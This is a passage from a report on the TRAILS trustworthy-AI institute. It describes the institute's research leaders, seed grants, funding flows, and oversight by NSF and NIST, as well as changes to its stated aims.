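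But changing someone's gist doesn't necessarily improve it. Another study led by Broniatowski, described in TRAILS's *News*, found that clear and simple messages matter both for correcting online misinformation and for spreading it. A company could use a simple, reassuring gist to make people trust its product more than they should, which would work against the institute's aim of matching trust to reliability. Broniatowski's advice to intelligence analysts in a 2019 paper offers a partial safeguard. He recommended giving policymakers the precise details alongside the bottom line, so a reader who doubts the summary can check it.

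The two researchers have continued this work together through TRAILS. Their latest project, which Ventsias describes, tests whether meaningful explanations suited to people's worldviews restore trust after an AI failure better than technical detail alone. Reyna is also applying the distinction to copyright law by studying whether potential jurors judge the similarity of two works by their overall feel or their surface features.

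### The deputy directorship

It is unclear exactly when Broniatowski became deputy director. The earliest known use of the title is in an announcement by TRAILS (2025) on 22 July 2025. The agenda for a TRAILS conference that February listed him only as co-PI and GW site lead, which suggests that he took the post between those dates, but this evidence is weak because the institute's GW faculty page also omits the title.

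Becoming deputy director doesn't seem to have changed his research duties. TRAILS describes his research in that role in the same terms it uses for the sense-making strand, which he had led since the launch.

Broniatowski has visibly taken a larger part in speaking for the whole institute. When TRAILS announced its second round of seed grants in 2024, it quoted Daumé and the managing director, Darren Cambridge. In the 2025 and 2026 announcements, Broniatowski appeared beside Daumé instead of Cambridge, and explained that TRAILS expected the new projects to find partners and outside money. The role is a sensible one for him because he first suggested the joint bid to Daumé, and it may relieve Daumé, who also runs a second institute.

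### Susan Ariel Aaronson: participation in government

Susan Ariel Aaronson, a research professor of international affairs at GW, leads the participatory governance strand. She also directs the university's Digital Trade and Data Governance Hub, according to Tech Policy Press' *Susan Aaronson*. Data governance means the rules and practices that determine who may collect, share and use data. TRAILS and the hub held a joint conference on the gaps in those rules for large language models and how to fill them.

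Aaronson's strand takes participation beyond individual products. A workshop with nurses can improve one hospital system, whereas a national rule on training data could affect every developer in the country. The review by Magana Arango and Shilton shows how differently governments have gone about involving the public:

- Canada used working groups, meetings with entrepreneurs, workshops with companies, public comment periods, and seminars with activists, charities and citizens.
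- Colombia relied on public comments and small groups of experts.
- Mexico ran a national survey, then gave the results to working groups of local experts and institutions.

These methods give the public very different amounts of power. Magana Arango and Shilton drew on the "ladder" of participation that the planning scholar Sherry Arnstein proposed in 1969. It runs from no real participation, through consultation and partnership, to control by citizens. A comment period is in the middle of the ladder at best, because officials can read every comment without changing anything. A survey reaches more people but lets the government choose the questions.

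Participation in government can also be fragile. When the two researchers repeated their 2023 searches a year later, information about projects in several countries had disappeared after changes of leadership. Colombia's AI policy website had gone offline under a new administration. A missing website makes it harder for citizens to find out what became of their advice, though it doesn't prove that the policy has ended. Shilton is now studying how local governments in Maryland and Washington, D.C., involve the public in decisions about AI.

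### Virginia Byrne and Morgan State

Virginia Byrne, an associate professor of higher education and student affairs, leads the Morgan State site. According to Byrne's TRAILS page, Byrne leads community-driven projects on AI and education, but the page doesn't name any. The publications it lists are about life and learning online, especially harassment, privacy and how students judge what they read.

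The studies of judgement are the most relevant to AI. Lateral reading means leaving a web page to find out what other sources say about it, instead of judging the page by its appearance. McGrew and Byrne (2021) tested 420 high school students before and after lessons in the skill, and the students made progress in investigating who was behind a page. A second study, in 2022, examined class discussions during four such lessons in six classes. Teachers and students talked mostly about the particular sources in front of them and much less about how to investigate a source, which students need to know when they meet a new page. Lateral reading is harder with chatbots, because an answer may have no identifiable author to look up, but checking other sources is still useful.

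Byrne also helped review 90 publications on designing technology for children's privacy and security. In most of that research, children gave feedback but had little say in its direction. TRAILS aims to avoid such limited participation, and Byrne's experience studying it should help.

Morgan State's part in TRAILS is much wider than Byrne's own research. The university lists three core faculty members, Byrne and two computer scientists, along with 23 affiliates in fields from philosophy to industrial engineering, and 21 students, most of them undergraduates. Its researchers' joint projects with Maryland contribute to several strands. One group is doing mainly technical work, adapting AI tools for improving mathematics teaching so that they also work for music, art and physical education. Another is using participatory design, asking young people, parents and teachers what AI literacy should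 mean. A third will have students help design a certificate in the responsible use of AI in public health, and will study how this affects their trust, which is a sense-making question. None of the three is mainly about governance, so they provide less support for that part of the claim that Morgan State works across all four strands.

### Changes since 2023, and Cornell's position

Apart from the deputy directorship, the known changes among these six are academic promotions. TRAILS now lists Byrne as an associate professor, up from assistant professor, and Broniatowski as a professor, up from associate professor. The same four people still lead the strands, which gives the research unusual continuity but also means that no strand has yet had to replace its leader.

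TRAILS doesn't seem to have explained publicly why Reyna is a site lead and not a co-PI. NSF's limit of four co-PIs can't be the whole reason, because TRAILS gives the title to five people. Reyna's not leading a strand can't be the whole reason either, because Byrne is a co-PI and doesn't lead one.

The most likely explanation is that Cornell began as a smaller participant. The bid that Broniatowski proposed to Daumé involved Maryland, GW and Morgan State. TRAILS's *On a Mission* still lists Cornell separately from those three universities, much as Maryland's launch announcement did. The main list on the institute's team page includes only two Cornell professors, Reyna and the information scientist Malte Jung, and six from Morgan State. Reyna's influence on the research is greater than one would expect from those numbers, because much of Broniatowski's work at GW is based on fuzzy-trace theory.

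## How money, staff and outside oversight are organised

### From the federal award to the universities

To encourage collaboration, TRAILS has budgeted its $20 million federal award so that no university receives a majority. Maryland can therefore keep no more than $10 million, although the whole award passes through it.

The rule caps the largest share but sets no minimum, so Maryland and GW could take $9 million each and leave $1 million apiece for Morgan State and Cornell. TRAILS doesn't seem to publish the actual shares. A fuller plan probably exists, because NSF's *National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Research Institutes Accelerating* (2021), which set the rules of the competition, required applicants to explain how they would divide money among partners, resolve conflicts, end projects that no longer fitted and replace leaders. TRAILS doesn't seem to have published that part of its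 proposal either.

Under the same rules, NIST transfers its contribution to NSF, which combines the money and manages the award. Neither agency seems to have said publicly how much of the $20 million comes from NIST.

NSF had committed $17.2 million by September 2025, less than halfway through the five years, according to HigherGov. That was 86% of the total and left about $2.8 million to come. NSF has promised this money, but the universities may not yet have spent it. HigherGov's breakdown by federal account gives a much lower sum, $7,626,273. This is probably an older total, because the University of Maryland College of Information describes the same sum as the amount awarded to date.

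### The staff and UMIACS

TRAILS hired its managing director, Darren Cambridge, around the time of its first seed grants, in January 2024. According to UMIACS's *Darren Cambridge*, the job involves connecting faculty and students at the four universities and working with people from traditionally underrepresented communities outside them. AIM's *Darren Cambridge* lists Cambridge among the staff of AIM, the other institute that Daumé directs, but gives only the TRAILS title, so it is unclear whether Cambridge also works for AIM.

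Mallory Smith, the director of outreach and strategy, is based in the same GW engineering department as Broniatowski. The AI Institutes directory lists Smith among the TRAILS leadership, with expertise in innovation and partnerships. Smith also directs special events at GW TAI, the university's trustworthy AI initiative. Charlotte Avery, the program impact manager, runs programmes based on participatory design, especially in education and workforce training, according to TRAILS's *Charlotte Avery*.

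TRAILS has administrative offices at Maryland and GW, the two universities that provide its director and deputy director. Its postal address is at UMIACS, the Maryland computing institute that gives it administrative and technical support. Childs (2026), in *Director's Message to UMIACS March 2026*, presented this role as recognition of UMIACS's experience with large multi-university projects. UMIACS has more than 130 faculty members, brings in over $30 million a year in outside research funding, and also manages an NSF-funded institute for quantum simulation. GW staff also support TRAILS.

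David Jacobs, who works on computer vision, became director of UMIACS on 6 September 2026, according to the University of Maryland's *David Jacobs Named Director of UMIACS* (2026). He succeeded Andrew Childs, who had been interim director for 14 months. The change does not affect who leads TRAILS, but UMIACS handles much of the institute's administration. In *Director's Message to UMIACS September 2026*, Jacobs (2026) said he wanted more contact with policymakers in Washington, D.C., and closer partnerships with industry. TRAILS could help him reach policymakers, as its members have already run AI workshops and seminars on Capitol Hill.

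Money may matter more to TRAILS than the change of director. In *Director's Message to UMIACS June/July 2026*, Childs (2026) mentioned cuts to the UMIACS base budget, part of wider reductions across the Maryland campus. He credited the business and technical staff with keeping UMIACS strong. Neither he nor Jacobs said whether the cuts had affected TRAILS.

### How a seed grant works

TRAILS's leaders use seed grants to steer research beyond their own groups. The *Call for Research Funding Proposals* for the first round, in 2023, was open to faculty in any discipline at the four universities. Applicants had four pages to describe a project of up to 12 months and connect it with at least one of the four research strands. TRAILS suggested a limit of $150,000 in direct costs, such as salaries, student wages, travel and payments to research participants. The limit did not cover overheads, which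 universities charge for buildings and administration.

Each funded team had to submit a report within a month of finishing and was expected to submit at least one paper for publication. TRAILS also wanted a plan for finding outside money, because it regarded the grants as pilot funding.

It has now announced four rounds.

| Announced | Projects | Total | Average per project |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 8 | About $1.5 million | About $190,000 |
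| Autumn 2024 | 5 | $685,000 | $137,000 |
| July 2025 | 7 | Just over $750,000 | About $107,000 |
| August 2026 | 5 | Just over $515,000 | About $103,000 |

The 25 projects have received about $3.45 million, roughly a sixth of the full award. The 2026 total was about a third of the first round's, and TRAILS doesn't seem to have explained the fall. Part of it may be due to accounting. The first round's eight projects would have cost only $1.2 million at the suggested limit, so that round's total probably includes overheads or some exceptions to the limit. If the later totals leave out overheads, the real fall is smaller than it looks.

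TRAILS hopes that these sums will attract larger ones. In Maryland Today's *$750K in Seed Grants Awarded by UMD-Led Coalition on Trustworthy AI*, Broniatowski gave the example of the Morgan State and Maryland team that is adapting AI teaching tools for music, art and physical education. Its work led to a series of further grants, ending with $4.5 million from the Gates and Walton Family foundations. (The article places this project in the first round, but it was in the second.)

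That grant is worth more than all four rounds of seed funding. But it is for mathematics teaching, which the tools already covered before TRAILS paid to extend them to other subjects, so the researchers might have won it without the seed funding. A count of how many of the 25 projects won outside funding would be better evidence, but TRAILS doesn't seem to have published one.

### The 2026 round

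Three of the people who lead strands or sites received funding in August 2026. Broniatowski and Reyna's project on trust after AI failures will use cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of such failures. They will also examine how people's values affect whom they hold responsible. Shilton is working with Joseph Dunne of GW and Jwan Khisro of Maryland on the study of local governments, and they plan to produce guidance for cities and counties across the country.

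None of the institute's leaders are on the other three teams. Robin Butler and Vishnu Kumar of Morgan State and Hassanatu Blake of Maryland will develop the four-course public health certificate. Julia Mendelsohn and Charlotte Vaughn of Maryland will analyse how people express confidence, doubt and worry about AI in written survey answers. This could provide a way to measure trust without asking people to rate it on a scale.

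Nan Wu and Peng Wei of GW are doing the most technical project. They want to help drones make safer predictions over cities by using smaller AI systems that interpret images and language with less delay. They will test these systems in simulations with changing light and unexpected obstacles. TRAILS is funding the work on the assumption that users will trust a system if it is more reliable. In its project announcement, TRAILS mentions no plan to involve the people who live under the flight paths.

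Three of the five teams span two universities, and the other two span departments within one university, which the 2023 call also encouraged. Over the last three rounds, however, the money has gone mainly to GW and Maryland, the two universities that provide the strand leads. Of the 17 projects, 11 included someone from GW and 10 included someone from Maryland, while Morgan State and Cornell took part in three each. Reyna was on all three of Cornell's teams.

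Morgan State does much better in a separate programme for education and community work. In March 2026 TRAILS announced 11 Broader Impact Awards of up to $25,000 each, described in the University of Maryland's *TRAILS Announces 11 Broader Impact Awards*. Morgan State staff lead five of these projects and co-lead a sixth, in which Byrne and Sarah McGrew of Maryland will work with social studies teachers to design lessons that help students judge AI-generated text and media. Shilton also received an award, to develop measures of success for participatory AI projects. But Morgan State's six projects could together receive at most $150,000, about as much as one large seed grant.

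### Who chooses the projects

According to the 2023 call, the TRAILS research council reviews the proposals. Specialists in the relevant strand read each one, and the council can ask outside reviewers for help. Reviewers consider how well a proposal fits the institute's mission, whether its methods are feasible, whether its budget and timetable are realistic, and whether it crosses universities, schools or disciplines.

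TRAILS doesn't seem to publish a list of the council's members, so it is unclear whether the seven leaders sit on it. The strand leads would be natural members, as they are the obvious specialists. Strand and site leads also win grants. Of the 17 teams in the last three grant rounds, five included at least one of Broniatowski, Reyna and Shilton, and none included Daumé, Goldstein, Aaronson or Byrne.

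The call required applicants to disclose any conflict of interest among the people on their project, but it set no rule for reviewers, such as requiring a council member to leave the room when the council discusses a proposal from that member or a close colleague. The council may well have such a rule, and nothing suggests that any leader has judged their own application. Leaders also have good reasons to apply, since NSF chose TRAILS partly for their expertise. Still, outsiders cannot check how the council handles these cases. TRAILS could easily fix this by publishing the council's membership and its rule on when members must stand aside.

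### What NSF and NIST oversee

NSF's oversight is more demanding than for an ordinary grant. The institute's key people had to hold a retreat to plan its strategy within 90 days of the start. Each year NSF reviews every institute's progress and plans, with an emphasis on research, education, wider participation and knowledge transfer to outside users. Further support depends on a satisfactory result. NSF may visit an institute or call its leaders in, and may bring a panel of outside experts.

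The PI must also submit a report at least 90 days before the end of each budget period. If it is late, NSF delays the next instalment and any other proposals it is considering from the PI and co-PIs. A late report from TRAILS could therefore hold up money for unrelated research by Daumé and his co-PIs, which gives them all a personal reason to meet the deadline.

NSF doesn't seem to have published its reviews of TRAILS or the institute's annual reports. NSF continued to commit money it was entitled to withhold, which is indirect evidence that the early reviews went well. If HigherGov's total is right, NSF had only about 14% of the award left to commit by September 2025, so it has little left to withhold, though it can still suspend or end its support. The only report NSF requires for the general public is a brief summary of results, due within 120 days of the award's end, which is too late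 for readers to influence the work done under the award. For TRAILS, the deadline is late September 2028.

NIST receives copies of the reports and can join site visits. It is also a research partner. The 2021 call proposed that NIST and the new institute work together on benchmarks, data sets and best practices for building, buying and evaluating AI systems. NIST employees cannot take money from the award, but NIST can pay them to join the research.

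TRAILS has other connections to NIST. One team in the 2024 seed round planned to use NIST's guidance on trustworthy AI in a toolkit for university projects that use chatbots. According to the University of Maryland's *UMD TRAILS Joins Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium*, TRAILS also helps lead Maryland's part in the consortium, a group of organisations that NIST brought together. The other leader is a university laboratory that works for the Defense Department.

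Working closely with TRAILS probably makes NIST a better-informed overseer, since its staff see the work first-hand, but it also makes NIST less detached, because a poor review of TRAILS would reflect badly on their joint projects. This is less of a problem because NSF controls the award and can bring in outside experts.

### The advisory board and the ethnographers

NSF requires every AI institute to have an external advisory board. It told applicants not to approach or identify possible members until they had won funding, so the TRAILS proposal could not have named any. More than three years after the launch, TRAILS doesn't seem to have published a list of members, the dates of any meetings or any of the board's advice. The board may still exist, and NSF may know who is on it. But an institute that argues for public participation and accountability in AI should be willing to say who advises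 it.

The award includes an unusual plan for ethnographers to study TRAILS itself. Ethnographers spend long periods observing a group and talking to its members, so they could record details that published papers rarely include. If a team decides to measure fairness by error rates, for instance, an ethnographer could note who made that choice, what alternatives they considered and which later policies depended on it.

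No findings from this study seem to be public yet. Once published, they could show far more about how the leaders make decisions than an annual report would. But the study isn't a substitute for outside oversight, because the award pays for it, one of the institute's leaders runs the strand it belongs to, and ethnographers cannot withhold money or require changes.

### A change in the stated aims

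TRAILS has changed how it describes the people it wants to involve. At the launch, Maryland emphasised communities that AI developers had previously marginalised, as did NIST in its announcement. The later wording refers to everyone in the country.

| Subject | Wording in the 2023 call | Later wording |
|---|---|---|
| Whose interests participatory design should serve | Diverse groups, "particularly those who have been previously marginalized" | "a broader range of stakeholders", with opportunities for "all Americans" |
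| Aim for communities | "Center voices that have been marginalized and minoritized in mainstream AI" | "equal opportunities for all Americans to shape and benefit from AI" |

The older wording gave some groups priority on the grounds that developers had neglected them, but the newer wording no longer gives any group priority. This is a substantive change on paper, and TRAILS doesn't seem to have explained it.

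The change is also incomplete. The GW home page for TRAILS still uses the 2023 language, as did the official award description that HigherGov reproduced in September 2025. That description commits the institute to a special focus on "historically marginalized and minoritized groups" in its education work.

Although the wording has changed, the Broader Impact Awards of March 2026 still reflect that focus. They will pay for workshops for families of children in special education, a summer camp for high school students in and around Baltimore, and training for teachers in under-resourced schools.
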